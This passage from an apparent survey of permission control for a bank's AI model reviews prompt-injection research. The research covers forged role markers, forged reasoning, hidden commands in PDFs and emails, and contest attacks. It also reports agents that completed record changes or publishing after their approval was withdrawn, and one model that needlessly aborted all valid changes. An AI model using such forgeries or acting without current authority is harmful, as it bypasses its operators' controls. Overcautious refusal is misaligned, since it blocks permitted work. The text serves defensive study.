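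Neither result settles whether a model forgets a rule in a long conversation. Each IH-Benchmark scenario has a single user message, although the model may then call several tools. McCauley and colleagues argue that longer conversations need a separate study, because a lower score could come from a harder task or a longer text rather than the conflict. MultiPer-Enterprise also uses single questions. The weaker results under long database policies suggest that length is a problem, but in those tests the rules themselves were long. When an analyst works with the assistant all afternoon, a short rule is followed by a lot of other text, which the model may handle better or worse than long rules.

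### Training models on conflicts

Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, describe how OpenAI trained GPT-5-Mini to handle conflicts between message roles. They define the right behaviour with sets of answers. Let *B* be the set of answers that all the more trusted roles allow, and *C* the set that satisfies the next role's instructions. The set of acceptable answers becomes

*B* ∩ *C* if any answer is in both sets, and stays *B* otherwise.

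Suppose the bank's developer message allows emails only to internal addresses. If the analyst asks for a summary of under 200 words, the model can follow both instructions and should do so. If she asks it to send an email to her private address, it can't follow both, so it should follow the developer message.

In each training task, a trusted message sets a rule, such as never revealing a PIN. A second model writes a less trusted message to try to make GPT-5-Mini break the rule, tests it, and revises it a limited number of times. GPT-5-Mini earns a reward if a short program finds that its answer follows the rule. A program is harder to fool than a judging model, but the training can use only rules that a program can check. To discourage needless refusals, some tasks contain harmless requests that look forbidden, such as asking for a password that the trusted message says is not confidential.

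| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Average resistance over 16 tests | 84.1% | 94.1% |
| Resistance to people who adapted their attacks | 63.8% | 88.2% |
| Developer message against user message | 83% | 95% |
| System message against developer message | 86% | 86% |
| Harmless requests handled correctly, similar to training | 79% | 100% |
| Harmless requests handled correctly, separate test | 91% | 90% |
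| Chat answers preferred to those of o1, an older model | 71% | 66% |
| User preference score | 0.46 | 0.40 |

The improvement against human attackers is impressive because the attackers could adapt to the trained model. The model got better at avoiding needless refusals only on tasks like those it had trained on, but it got no worse on other tasks, apart from a one-point drop. Its science and mathematics scores stayed about the same. Its answers in ordinary conversation became somewhat less appealing, but for a bank's assistant the gains probably outweigh that.

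Role-aware fine-tuning, which teaches a model the permissions of particular jobs, did less well. Almheiri and colleagues tested six language models on rearranged public data. When trained to answer only "true" or "false", the models wrongly granted between 20% and 31% of forbidden requests and wrongly denied between 5% and 12% of permitted ones. When trained to write the full answer or a refusal, the same models wrongly granted between 24% and 34% of forbidden requests and wrongly denied between 17% and 23% of permitted ones, or about one in five. Both errors were therefore more common overall when the models combined the access decision with writing the answer.

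Klisura and colleagues fine-tuned two small models on database permissions from Spider. Mistral 7B then reached a refusal F1 of 0.933 on new Spider questions, better than any design with a checker, but only 0.663 on BIRD. This kind of training may work well for a database that rarely changes, but the bank would need to retest the model whenever it added tables.

### Steering a model's activations

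Another approach changes a language model's activations while it answers. Activations are the lists of numbers that each layer computes from the text. The MultiPer-Enterprise researchers noticed that the same question produced different activations depending on which department's permissions the prompt stated. Their method, Activation-Space Anchored Access Control (AAAC), uses that difference.

For each department, AAAC averages the activations from sample questions to get an anchor, which represents typical permitted use. When a user asks a question, software measures how far the activations are from the anchor for that user's department. It lets the model answer normally if the distance is small and refuses if the distance is large. In between, it replaces the activation *h* with

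*h*′ = *h* + α(*c* − *h*) − β Σ(*c*ⱼ − *h*)

where *c* is the anchor for the user's department and each *c*ⱼ is the anchor of a department the user may not access. The second term moves the activation towards the user's own department, and the last term moves it away from the others. The researchers set α to 0.6 and β to 0.02, since stronger steering made the text less fluent.

Each pair of figures in the table gives the result for rules written in the prompt, then the result for AAAC.

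| Model | Restricted terms | Successful attacks | User's needs met | Extra time with AAAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.021, 0.007 | 27.8%, 9.3% | 0.761, 0.783 | 14.3% |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.018, 0.009 | 27.8%, 10.1% | 0.840, 0.839 | 25.2% |
| Gemma 7B | 0.033, 0.005 | 31.0%, 8.4% | 0.812, 0.752 | 10.3% |

The paper's headline reductions of up to 86.5% in violations and 90.7% in successful attacks match a comparison with a prompt that contained no access rules. Compared with a prompt that included the rules, AAAC reduced violations by 50% to 85% and successful attacks by 64% to 73%. That is still a substantial improvement, though Gemma's answers became less useful.

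*Permit*, by many of the same researchers, trains the adjustment instead of calculating it from averages. The researchers found that permissions change activations mainly along a few directions. In Qwen2.5-7B, which uses 3,584 numbers at each layer, 13 directions accounted for 80% of the change and 162 accounted for 95%. *Permit* learns a small set of such directions, projects the activation onto them, and applies a correction specific to the user's permission level. It leaves the rest of the model unchanged.

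The researchers tested it on questions about roughly 16,000 medical-system documents, with four job roles and four permission levels for each. The prompt contained the documents, including the parts the user wasn't allowed to see, as it does when the bank's assistant writes to the colleague. They report that between 0.0% and 2.5% of answers disclosed restricted information, and that the F1 score for correct, permitted facts was more than 18% higher than in earlier work. But the method needs training examples, and they used about 3,000 questions and answers for each permission level.

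Both methods require access to the model's activations, so the bank could use them on a model it runs itself but not through an ordinary commercial interface. Like separate adapters for each access group, they suit a few stable groups of users better than individual client lists.

### What a 1% error rate means

Suppose the bank finds a model that gets only 1% of permission decisions wrong. Over 10,000 requests, it should expect

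10,000 × 0.01 = 100 errors.

Longer tasks give the model more chances to fail. If a task has 20 steps, each step has a 1% chance of error, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one error is

1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 18.2%

or about 1,820 of every 10,000 such tasks. In practice the errors are unlikely to be independent. A model that misreads the bank's policy at the first step will probably misread it again later in the same task. If all the errors fell in the same few tasks, only 1% of tasks would contain one. If no task ever contained more than one error, the figure would be 20%.

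The benchmark scores don't apply directly to this calculation, because they mostly cover requests that conflict with a rule, and nobody knows how common those are at a particular bank. If 100 of the 10,000 requests conflicted with a rule, a model with GPT-5.4's overall score of 97.8% would break the rule in about two of them. If the same model wrongly refused 1% of the other 9,900, staff would get 99 needless refusals. The bank would hear many complaints about the refusals but might never learn of the two disclosures.

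An attacker controls how many conflicts the model faces, so even a low success rate per attempt can lead to a high overall risk. If each attempt has an independent 2.2% chance of success, the probability that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.978¹⁰⁰ ≈ 89%. A benchmark that tries a fixed list of attacks does not measure this risk from repeated attempts.

The rules in these tests are also clearer and more stable than a bank's. Klisura and colleagues point out that real access rules are often incomplete, overlapping or ambiguous, and that permissions change and people delegate them temporarily. The roles in their own tests stayed fixed. The scores also give equal weight to errors that a regulator would treat differently. In IH-Benchmark, formatting counts as much as disclosure, so a model could lose as many points for unwanted emojis as for leaking a customer's records.

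The bank could get a better estimate from its file server's log of refused and allowed requests. It could replay a sample of these to the assistant in a closed copy of the system, with the server's check switched off and made-up figures in the documents. It could then count separately how often the assistant allows requests the server refused and how often it refuses requests the server allowed. Most of the logged requests would come from honest staff, so the bank would still have to add hostile ones.

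## Forged roles, tags and approvals

Besides the false note from compliance, the surveyor's PDF could contain text made to look like a new message from the analyst. The model might act on either forgery even though the application correctly delivers the whole PDF as a tool result.

A person who read the note could phone compliance to check it, but the model has only the sequence of tokens, so it has to infer where a passage came from using the markers around it and its style. The markers should be enough, because the latest reserved token shows where a message began and the next word gives its role. *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* (Edelman, Edelman et al., 2026) proves that even a two-layer network can follow this rule without being misled by imitations. Ordinary training doesn't force a model to learn the rule, because the marker and the style of a message agree in ordinary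 conversations. A model that relies on style therefore does just as well until someone forges a message.

### Kinds of forgery

*SoK* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) classifies prompt injections by how the attacker constructs the text. Its taxonomy, PIAtlas, has six classes, two of which cover most forged metadata. Structural spoofing imitates the format of trusted messages, while social engineering uses ordinary prose to give the model a reason to comply.

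| Forgery | What the PDF might contain | PIAtlas class |
|---|---|---|
| Role label | A heading that attributes the next lines to the analyst | Structural spoofing |
| Template marker | The characters that the chat template uses to start a message | Structural spoofing |
| Configuration-like field | A data field that lists the memo as cleared | Structural spoofing |
| Invented conversation | An exchange in which the analyst has already agreed | Structural spoofing |
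| Counterfeit tool result | A false reply from the staff directory | Structural spoofing |
| Claimed approval | A sentence saying that compliance has agreed | Social engineering |

The two classes need different defences, since a filter that removes template markers will not catch a false claim in plain English. A claimed approval may not contain an instruction, and *Prompt Injection Through Forensic Evidence* (2026) notes that current defences look for instructions and can therefore miss a false statement. It also cites a 2026 test by Thornton in which planted comments, claiming that code had already passed an audit, did not significantly change the verdicts of eight code-review models. That result is only mildly reassuring, because a code reviewer can inspect the code itself, while nothing in the loan file would show the assistant whether compliance had really agreed.

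### Measuring a model's internal sense of role

Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, looked for the role that a model internally assigns to each token. They trained a probe, a simple classifier that predicts the role from the model's activations, on passages of ordinary web text. Each passage appeared unchanged five times, once inside each of five roles' markers: system, user, assistant, tool and reasoning (the working that a model writes before it answers). Since the text was the same in all five versions, the probe could learn only the effect of the markers. Real conversations wouldn't have isolated that effect, because user messages have user markers and also sound like users.

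They tested the probe on a conversation about gardening, using OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b. With the correct markers, the probe gave the model's reasoning an average 85% probability of being reasoning, compared with 3% for the user's text and 5% for the assistant's answers. The figure for the reasoning was still 83% after they removed every marker. When they put the whole conversation inside user markers, it was 85%, and the probe gave the same text only a 2% probability of coming from a user. Text that sounded like reasoning had the same effect inside the model as a real reasoning marker, and its style outweighed the marker when the two conflicted.

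Ye and colleagues ran a larger test on 200 real conversations and four models with roughly 20 to 120 billion parameters. They put the users' messages inside tool markers, where the hidden text in the surveyor's PDF also sits. The probe still assigned the messages a 76% to 88% probability of being user text, and never more than a 20% probability of being tool output.

### Role confusion and successful attacks

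Ye and colleagues tested whether this confusion affects behaviour by forging reasoning. They had a second model write a justification for a harmful request in the target model's reasoning style, then added it to the user's message. Six OpenAI models complied with at most 4% of the harmful requests when these were sent alone or with standard attacks, but with about 60% when forged reasoning was added. In that condition, the GPT-5 models complied less often than the others, at 17% to 52%.

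Absurd justifications, such as the colour of the user's shirt, worked almost as often as plausible ones (60% versus 63%). But when the researchers reworded the forgeries to remove the style while keeping the argument, the success rate fell from 61% to 10%, and the probe's readings fell from 79% to 29%. Before the rewording, the forged reasoning had scored higher on the probe than the models' genuine reasoning, which scored 68%.

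They also tested an agent that had to summarise a web page containing a hidden command to upload a private file. They wrapped the command in 212 framings and ran 1,000 attempts. The attack succeeded in 2% of the attempts that the probe rated least like user text and 70% of those it rated most like user text. Framings that claimed the command came from the user made up 24% of the total but all of the top 5% in the probe's ratings. A plain statement of authorship can therefore shift a model's activations in the same direction as a real marker.

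Role confusion doesn't guarantee that an attack will work, however. In another test, ordinary fake user commands succeeded at most 2% of the time on every model except gpt-oss-20b, where the rate was 26%. Ye and colleagues think the models had memorised common attacks, which would leave them vulnerable to unfamiliar ones. This fits their finding that adding forged reasoning raised the success rate to 56–70%.

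### Content and structure

Ye and colleagues conclude that models can't distinguish text that sounds like a role from text that has that role. That is probably too strong, because role markers also affect how models classify text. Edelman and colleagues tested content and markers separately by asking models whether a passage had come from a tool. In one version, real messages appeared under the wrong role. In the other, imitation markers surrounded random web text that gave no clue to its author. Misleading content hardly ever fooled Gemini 3.6 Flash, but imitation markers did. GPT-5.4 had more trouble with misleading content. The results changed with the wording of the question, so they are only a rough guide to each model.

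To study how training produces these habits, Edelman and colleagues trained small two-layer models on artificial conversations in which each role tended to use different tokens. Training had three stages:

1. The model learned from conversations that mostly had no markers. One in ten had imitation markers made of ordinary tokens.
2. It learned from conversations with real reserved tokens, as a chat model does.
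3. It learned to give the right response when a message used another role's typical tokens.

After the second stage, the model relied on content, so misleading content fooled it but imitation markers did not. After the third stage, it relied on markers instead, so imitation markers fooled it and misleading content no longer did. Forgeries that combined both cues worked throughout. The last two stages contained no imitation markers, so a model that trusted every marker did as well as one that trusted only real ones. Training against misleading content therefore made the model rely on markers without teaching it to tell which were real.

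Frontier models were also vulnerable to the combination. Edelman and colleagues used AgentDojo's simulated office tasks to compare how often a model carried out a malicious task when the request came from the real user and when it came from a forged user inside a tool result.

| Model | Real user asked | Forged user asked |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 49.8% | 47.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 28.6% | 29.7% |
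| Claude Opus 4.8 | 34.8% | 22.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 65.5% | 43.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 66.6% | 61.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 46.9% | 45.2% |

Most of the models treated forged user messages almost exactly like real ones. GPT-5.4 had almost always followed the user over a conflicting tool result in IH-Benchmark, so a good score against plain instructions may be a poor guide to how a model handles forged messages.

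The attacker in this test could insert any text into a tool result, but many tools alter quotation marks and line breaks. AgentDojo's default format alters them, and with that format the attack failed on Claude Opus 5, but forged requests to GPT-5.4 still succeeded 87% as often as real ones. With JSON, another common format, the attack worked on both models, and forged requests succeeded 83% and 84% as often as real ones.

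### What attackers tried in an open contest

Researchers wrote those forgeries themselves, whereas *LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) collected attacks from 839 contest participants, who tried to make a simulated email assistant send a message its user hadn't requested. An attack email had to reach the model, get past any defence and trigger a tool call with the right recipient and content. Participants knew how the defences worked but couldn't see the model's output. They made 461,640 attempts between December 2024 and April 2025.

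The leading teams often copied template markers to fake a new user message. Others disguised characters, switched languages or added invented conversations about the user's task. Against GPT-4o-mini, text that seemed to belong to the task worked better than direct commands. One successful email had no markers and read like a friendly reminder from a stressed colleague, who offered pizza and beer as thanks.

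Damianakis and Psounis labelled 4,000 attack templates from the contest's first phase and compared them with 4,663 from standard benchmarks. Structural spoofing appeared in 76% of the contest templates and 35% of the benchmark templates, and social engineering appeared in 67% and 29% respectively. A defence that does well on those benchmarks may therefore have been tested against fewer forgeries than a determined attacker would use.

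Fewer than 1% of attempts in the first phase succeeded, but participants could keep trying. In one scenario, they had to extract a profit forecast from another email, much as an attacker at the bank might try to extract the default estimate. With GPT-4o-mini and all the defences combined, 16.6% of the teams that tried this eventually succeeded. In the second phase, which had stronger defences, nobody got past all of them combined on GPT-4o-mini.

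These were 2024 models, but the attacks also worked on some later ones. When Abdelnabi and colleagues replayed contest attacks against GPT-5 with high reasoning and no detector, 22.8% succeeded. They later had GPT-5.4 write 500 new attacks based on the successful patterns, and 18% of these worked on GPT-5.4-mini and 2% on GPT-5.2. They did not try to improve the attacks that failed.

### Removing reserved tokens

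Anyone can type the characters that represent a reserved token, and the tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, may convert them into that token. Yang, Jang and Lim (2026), in *Nameless Tokenization*, found that this was possible with all 256 tokenizers they checked for open models. The usual fix is a setting that treats these characters as ordinary text, but 56.6% of the tokenizers remained vulnerable with it on, because it often misses the markers for tool calls and reasoning. They propose processing untrusted text with a version of the tokenizer that cannot produce reserved tokens.

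In *Same Bytes, Different Authority*, Zhan, Song and colleagues (2026) measured how much the reserved tokens contribute to an attack's success. They placed forged messages in tool results and kept the visible text the same, changing only how the tokenizer handled the markers. A further test, on separate cases, let an attacker search for other spellings of the markers. The table shows the share of attacks that succeeded.

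| Model | Reserved tokens kept | Reserved tokens removed | Removed, attacker tries other spellings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 84.8% | 75.3% | 81.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 98.2% | 39.7% | 92.2% |
| GLM-4.5 | 71.5% | 11.1% | 70.4% |
| Seed-OSS-36B | 85.0% | 26.2% | 72.6% |

Removing the markers greatly weakened the standard attack on three of the four models, but an attacker who adapted regained most of the lost effectiveness. On three models, the attack worked best when it replaced each marker with an ordinary token that the model represents in a similar way.

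The benefit of removing reserved tokens also depends on the rest of the prompt. In Yang and colleagues' tests, removing them reduced the success rate of forged user messages from 99.9% to 92.8% when the system message only described the task. The researchers then added a sentence telling the model to treat the user's message as data. On Ministral 3 8B, this stopped every plain injection, but 99.0% of forged messages still worked. Removing the reserved tokens as well cut that figure to 23.3%. With the basic prompt, however, removing the tokens raised the success rate of forged system messages from 46.9% to 68.0%.

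A bank that runs its own model should still remove reserved tokens, because Yang and colleagues' method has almost no effect on ordinary tasks. But this defence would not have stopped the forgeries that worked on GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 5, which contained no real reserved tokens.

### Marking untrusted passages

The application can also mark untrusted text and tell the model not to obey anything inside the marks, a method called spotlighting. The version in *No More, No Less* (2026) surrounds each tool result with random twelve-character strings that are new for each run. An attacker can't fake the end of the passage without predicting the closing string.

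According to *Prompt Injection Through Forensic Evidence*, spotlighting reduced successful attacks from over 50% to below 2% when it was introduced in 2024, but its developers warned that attackers could copy a fixed marking once they knew it. Spotlighting did much worse against people who could adapt. In the LLMail-Inject scenario with the profit forecast, 52.9% of teams eventually beat it on GPT-4o-mini, even though they didn't know the exact markings. A judging model did better, but 31.8% of teams still got past it. *PARSE* (2026) notes that spotlighting gives no signal when an attack resembles normal document content, as a false note from compliance would.

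*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) explains the limit formally. If the marking preserves all the information in the text, then for any model that obeys a hidden instruction in unmarked text, there is a possible model that obeys it in marked text too. The warning, like other stated permissions, therefore works only if the bank's model respects the marks.

*LTBD* (2026) trains boundary markers whose effect comes from learned internal values instead of their visible characters. Copying the characters gave attackers almost no advantage over a plain injection. However, training included the same five kinds of forgery as the test, so the result is weak evidence of how well the markers resist new kinds.

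### Training on forgeries

Edelman and colleagues tested how far such training carries over. They fine-tuned two copies of Qwen3.5-27B, one to resist misleading content and the other to resist imitation markers. The table shows how often each copy correctly identified a passage's source. None of the test forgeries had appeared in training.

| Forgery | Original model | Trained on content | Trained on markers |
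|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading content | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Imitation of Qwen's own markers | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Other imitation markers | 0% | 36.2% | 100% |

Training on one kind of example worked perfectly on new examples of that kind and hardly at all on the other kind. The test measured only whether the model named the right source, but the result suggests that developers need to train on both. Meta SecAlign, a model trained to resist prompt injection, shows the same weakness in a more realistic setting. Fewer than 5% of attacks succeeded against it on older benchmarks, but 32% of the replayed LLMail-Inject attacks did. OpenAI's IH-Challenge training held up better against people who adapted their attacks, though some attacks still succeeded.

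### Separate embeddings for each role

An embedding is the list of numbers that represents a token when it enters the model. Normally, the word "approved" has the same embedding in the bank's policy as in the surveyor's PDF. Some researchers propose adding a second list of numbers for the role:

input = *E*(token) + *R*(role)

Software sets *R*, so nothing an attacker writes can change it. It labels every token with the role, not just the start of the message. As with markers, the model still has to learn to use this signal instead of style.

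Edelman and colleagues note that studies of role embeddings report better resistance to prompt injection but didn't test forged template markers. Yang and colleagues tested released models whose developers had trained them to keep instructions and data apart. Removing reserved tokens gave these models no further protection because the training already worked so well, but the training lowered accuracy on ordinary tasks by 11.4 percentage points. The bank can't add this protection to a commercial model because it requires retraining the model.

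### Checking the model's sense of role

The application has the true role of every message, so it can compare each one with the role the model seems to assign. Edelman and colleagues first tried asking the model who had sent a passage. This caught every forgery until they added an instruction to answer falsely. Detection then fell to 0% on Gemma 4 31B and to 25% on Qwen3.5-27B.

They had more success with a probe like Ye and colleagues'. They trained theirs on whole conversations filled with random tokens, in which only the markers distinguished the roles. If the probe finds text in a tool result that the model represents as something other than tool output, software can flag it. On both models, the probe caught more than 99% of forgeries, including those with the instruction to answer falsely, and raised no false alarms.

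This is the most promising result of any defence here, but the test counted only forgeries that had fooled the model at least once in eight runs, and the attackers did not tune their text to evade the probe. Like activation steering, the probe can be used only by whoever runs the model. Its most important limit is that it detects text with a forged sender but doesn't check whether statements are true. The model could still process a false note in the PDF about compliance's approval as document text, and the probe would then have nothing to flag.

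### Signed approvals

Compliance could sign its approvals, as the login server signs access tokens. But printing the signature in the prompt adds no security by itself, because the model can't verify a signature just by reading it. A forger could invent a similar string or copy a real signature from another approval. The model could call a tool to check the signature, but hidden text might cause it to skip that step.

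Software therefore has to verify the signature before the model reads the approval:

1. Compliance's system signs a record that names the memo, its version, the permitted recipient and an expiry time.
2. The application verifies the signature and checks that the record matches the current request.
3. If both checks pass, the application states the approval in a developer message. Otherwise, it tells the model that no valid approval exists.
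4. The mail service checks the same record before it sends the email.

The third step gives the model reliable information, but the approval is still only a stated permission. The fourth step enforces it, so even if the false note in the PDF convinces the model, the mail service will find no signed record and refuse to send the memo's contents.

Damianakis and Psounis list verifying authority outside the prompt as a counter to social engineering, but they don't measure how well it works. The argument for it is based on how signatures work, and a signature covers only what the signer vouches for. If the surveyor's firm signed its PDF, the bank could confirm that nobody had changed it since, but someone at the firm might have added the hidden text before signing.

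## Permissions that change or get lost during a task

A valid signature proves that compliance approved something, but not that the approval still holds. In the bank example, the assistant opens the shipping firm's file an hour before the analyst loses the client, and it sends the email an hour after. The approval is genuine, and the ten o'clock check was correct when it ran.

### The gap between checking and using

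Security engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use problem. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) illustrates it with a software deployment. An agent reads that the owner has approved a release and prepares it. The owner then withdraws the approval, which was the only one. The files, their destination and the specification stay the same. Before releasing the files, the service checks that they are still the version the agent prepared. They are, so it deploys them and reports success.

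The version check worked, but it covered the wrong record. One service holds the files and another holds the approval, and either can change without the other. Similarly, the bank's mail service could confirm that the summary is the exact draft the analyst saw without detecting that she is no longer assigned to the client.

Agents often leave a long gap between the permission check and the action, because they plan, read documents and wait for people in between. LangChain, a widely used agent framework, can pause an agent until a person approves a tool call. Even if the approval comes an hour later, LangChain runs the call as the model wrote it, without rereading the approval policy or the data. OpenHands, an open platform for coding agents, treats confirmed actions the same way. Santos-Grueiro also collected seventeen security advisories for deployed agent products in which an approval stayed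 in force after something changed or never covered what the agent did.

### One complete, current justification

Santos-Grueiro proposes a rule called commit-time authorization. At the moment an action takes effect, at least one complete and current justification has to cover that exact action. A justification has five parts:

| Part | What must be true | For the analyst's email |
|---|---|---|
| Grant (*g*) | The permission is still live and names this action | The approval to send this summary to this colleague stands |
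| Premises (*P*) | The facts behind the permission still hold | The client is still on the analyst's list |
| Dependencies (*O*) | Any steps that had to come first are finished | Compliance has completed its review |
| Binding (*b*) | The request matches what the permission covers | The recipient and the text are the approved ones |
| Eligibility (*e*) | The route to the action is still open | Nobody has cancelled the task |

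Let *x* stand for the requested action together with the state of all the records at that moment, and *C* for the set of justifications the agent can offer. The action is authorized if

there is a *J* in *C* such that Valid(*x*, *J*)

where, with ∧ meaning "and",

Valid(*x*, *J*) = Live(*g*) ∧ Current(*P*) ∧ Ready(*O*) ∧ Bound(*b*) ∧ Eligible(*e*) ∧ Coherent(*J*)

The last condition, Coherent, means that all five parts belong to the same justification. (The full definition also requires that no part the policy calls for is missing and that each comes from a service trusted to supply it.)

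An action needs only one valid justification. If two managers approve an email and one later changes her mind, the other's approval still covers it. A system that refused whenever any approval had lapsed would block legitimate work.

### Two invalid approvals that look like a valid one

The rule fails without the coherence condition. In Santos-Grueiro's example, an agent tries to change the status of a support ticket. Someone gives approval 3 when the ticket is at version 7. The ticket then moves to version 8, and someone gives approval 4 for the new version. Someone later revokes approval 4 but not approval 3.

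| Justification | Is the approval live? | Is its ticket version current? | Valid? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval 3 | Yes | No (version 7) | No |
| Approval 4 | No | Yes (version 8) | No |
| Approval 3's grant with approval 4's version | Yes | Yes (version 8) | Only if nothing checks that they belong together |

If a program checks first for a live approval and then for a claim about the current version, both checks correctly pass. Both claims are genuine and up to date, but no live approval covers the change to version 8.

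The same could happen at the bank if compliance cleared version 7 of the default memo for release and the credit team then raised the estimate in version 8. If compliance also cleared version 8 but withdrew that clearance an hour later, a careless check could combine the old clearance with the new version number and release the higher estimate.

To prevent this, each service signs its claim together with an identifier for the justification it belongs to, and the checker rejects any justification that mixes claims with different identifiers. Santos-Grueiro verified with a proof-checking program that, if the services sign honestly and never reuse an identifier, every justification the checker accepts contains a live approval given for the current version. This holds only when the policy requires a version. The mixed approval comes from constructed tests, so there is no evidence yet of how often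 it happens in practice.

### Do agents notice the change?

An agent that noticed the change could stop by itself. Santos-Grueiro tested how often agents do this by giving five models 18 tasks that involved permanently changing records on test services. The system prompt allowed these record changes only while the approval was still valid and the conditions under which someone gave it still held.

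Partway through a task, the owner of a record withdrew an approval or changed a fact that the approval depended on. The agent either got no signal, received a factual notice of the change with the result of its preparation step, or had a tool for looking up the current status. Each model had 36 runs of each kind on services that didn't check the permission themselves. The table shows in how many runs the agent completed the task without authority.

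| Model | No signal | Notice | Status tool | Runs in which it used the status tool after the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 | 1 | 2 | 34 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 | 0 | 22 | 12 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 | 13 of 27 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 | 10 | 32 | 6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 | 15 | 26 | 0 |

Fable's totals are smaller because its provider's filter for cyber-related content, which also catches harmless security work, blocked 107 of the model's 288 runs in the study. The number blocked varied by task, so Fable's remaining runs are not a fair sample of all 18 tasks.

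The first column makes the models look worse than they are. In 22 of the 36 runs without a signal, none of the agent's tools could reveal the change, so any agent that finished the task did so without authority. The other 14 runs are a fairer test, because rereading the record would have exposed the change. GPT-5.6 Sol still finished the task without authority in eight of these runs, Sonnet in nine, Qwen in 11 and Gemma in 13. Fable did so in six of 11.

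The notice worked very well for the three frontier models. In 12 of Qwen's 15 failures with a notice, it sent the final change together with the preparation step, before the notice could arrive. The status tool helped only if the model used it, and only GPT-5.6 Sol used it consistently. The bank should therefore put changed permissions into the prompt, and repeat them in case compaction drops them, instead of relying on the assistant to look them up.

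Some agents were too cautious. In a separate study, models had to commit or abort a prepared change after seeing the result of a validity check. GPT-5.6 Sol committed only four of the 215 changes marked as invalid, but it also aborted all 54 valid ones because it would commit them only after another check, which the study didn't allow. Sonnet committed none of the invalid changes and 22 of the valid ones. Qwen, by contrast, committed 207 of the invalid changes.

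These studies used synthetic tasks, and the service study ran each task only once per condition, so small differences between models mean little. But the difference between 30 and zero for Sonnet is too large to be due to chance.

### Unauthorized work that scores as a success

Standard tests can miss this failure. In the τ-bench benchmark, an agent handles requests from a simulated shop customer. Santos-Grueiro took three of its tasks (an address change, a return and a cancellation) and added a permission, stored outside the shop's database, that could expire during the conversation.

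In one condition, the agent lost its permission just before its first change and had no way to detect the loss. Gemma, GPT-5.6 Sol, Fable and Sonnet still made the change in all 12 of their runs. The benchmark's official scorer gave every run full credit because it compares only the final database with the expected one, so the fault is in the scoring more than in the models. When the agents did get a notice, they all withheld the change. A bank comparing products by task success rate should still ask whether that rate includes work the agent had lost permission to do.

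The OpenHands test gave agents a longer job: fix two old bugs in Requests, a popular Python library, run the tests and publish the result. In some runs, the owner withdrew permission to publish to the live version after the agent had read the approval. When the publishing service checked only the code's version, GPT-5.6 Sol, Fable and Sonnet published without permission in all 12 runs, with code that passed every test. When the service also checked the approval as it published, it blocked all the unauthorized releases and allowed all 12 releases in runs where the permission stood.

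After the refusal, these three models published to a separately approved staging area in 11 of the 12 runs and stopped in the other. The instructions named that fallback, which probably explains why the models recovered so well. None of the three checked the approval's status before first trying to publish. Qwen and Gemma published nothing in 30 of their 32 runs, usually because they ran out of steps, so their results are little evidence about permissions.

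### Checking and acting in one step

An agent can't react to a change that comes after its last turn. In Santos-Grueiro's tests of LangChain's approval feature, the ticket's owner changed a fact after the model had written its request but before LangChain ran it. LangChain ran all 28 requests without authority.

In one case, an approval became invalid without any outside change. Each of the five models sent two updates to the same ticket in a single message, after a person had approved both for version 7. The first update moved the ticket to version 8, so the second no longer had a valid approval, but LangChain applied it anyway. The same could easily happen when an assistant edits a loan file twice in a row.

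Checking again just before acting catches earlier changes, but a change can still happen between the second check and the action. The service therefore has to combine the check and the action into a single step, usually by locking the record so that nobody else can change it while the service checks the justification and makes its own change.

Santos-Grueiro's design, CommitGate, selects a complete justification first, and the service that makes the change checks it again under the lock. In the tests, services built this way applied no unauthorized changes, largely because they enforced the same rule that the study used to judge them. The agents' next steps were more informative. In the service study, for each model, 42 of the 108 runs with a protected service and a changed permission left an authorized way to finish, such as correcting the request. GPT-5.6 Sol found it in 30, Gemma in 27,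 Sonnet in 16 and Qwen in nine. Fable found it in 29, and its provider refused the other 13.

CommitGate's check typically took 0.17 to 0.63 milliseconds longer than simpler authorization code that had the same evidence. The whole procedure, with separate services for approvals and records, took about 47 to 57 milliseconds, which few users would notice next to the time a model takes to write a request.

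The harder problem is deciding what an approval depends on. If the policy omits a relevant fact, the service will allow actions it should refuse, while including irrelevant facts leads to needless refusals. In the LangChain tests, each approval was tied to the whole ticket, so a change to an irrelevant field caused three or four needless refusals for each model. At the bank, an approval tied to every detail of the loan file would lapse whenever someone corrected a telephone number.

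### When approvals and records belong to different services

A lock works only within one service. The bank's mail service can lock the email, but not the staff directory where the manager reassigns clients. CommitGate handles this with a reservation, which is a short-lived, single-use permission for the exact action and version of the record. The approval service issues the reservation after checking the justification, and the service making the change uses it up as it does so.

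For as long as the reservation lasts, withdrawing the original approval has no effect. If a reservation lasts τ seconds and each service's clock is within ε seconds of the true time, the action can happen up to

τ + 2ε

seconds after the approval service issued the reservation. With a ten-second reservation and clocks accurate to a thousandth of a second, that is 10.002 seconds. If the manager reassigns the client one second after the reservation, the email can still go out for about nine more. This is a big improvement on two hours, but a bank that needs immediate withdrawal would have to use reservations it can cancel or make the two services commit together.

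Very short reservations can expire before an agent can use them. In one test with 16 simultaneous requests, almost none finished within 100 milliseconds with a slow client program, but over 95% did with a better one. Longer reservations don't help when many agents want to change the same record. Only one of 16 simultaneous requests succeeded, because the first change made the version in the other 15 reservations out of date. Those agents would need to read the record and get approval again.

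Santos-Grueiro did not test outages, deliberate overloading or services in different data centres, and used only a simulated clock to test withdrawal during a reservation. The design also depends on every route to the record passing through the check.

### Old approvals in new tasks

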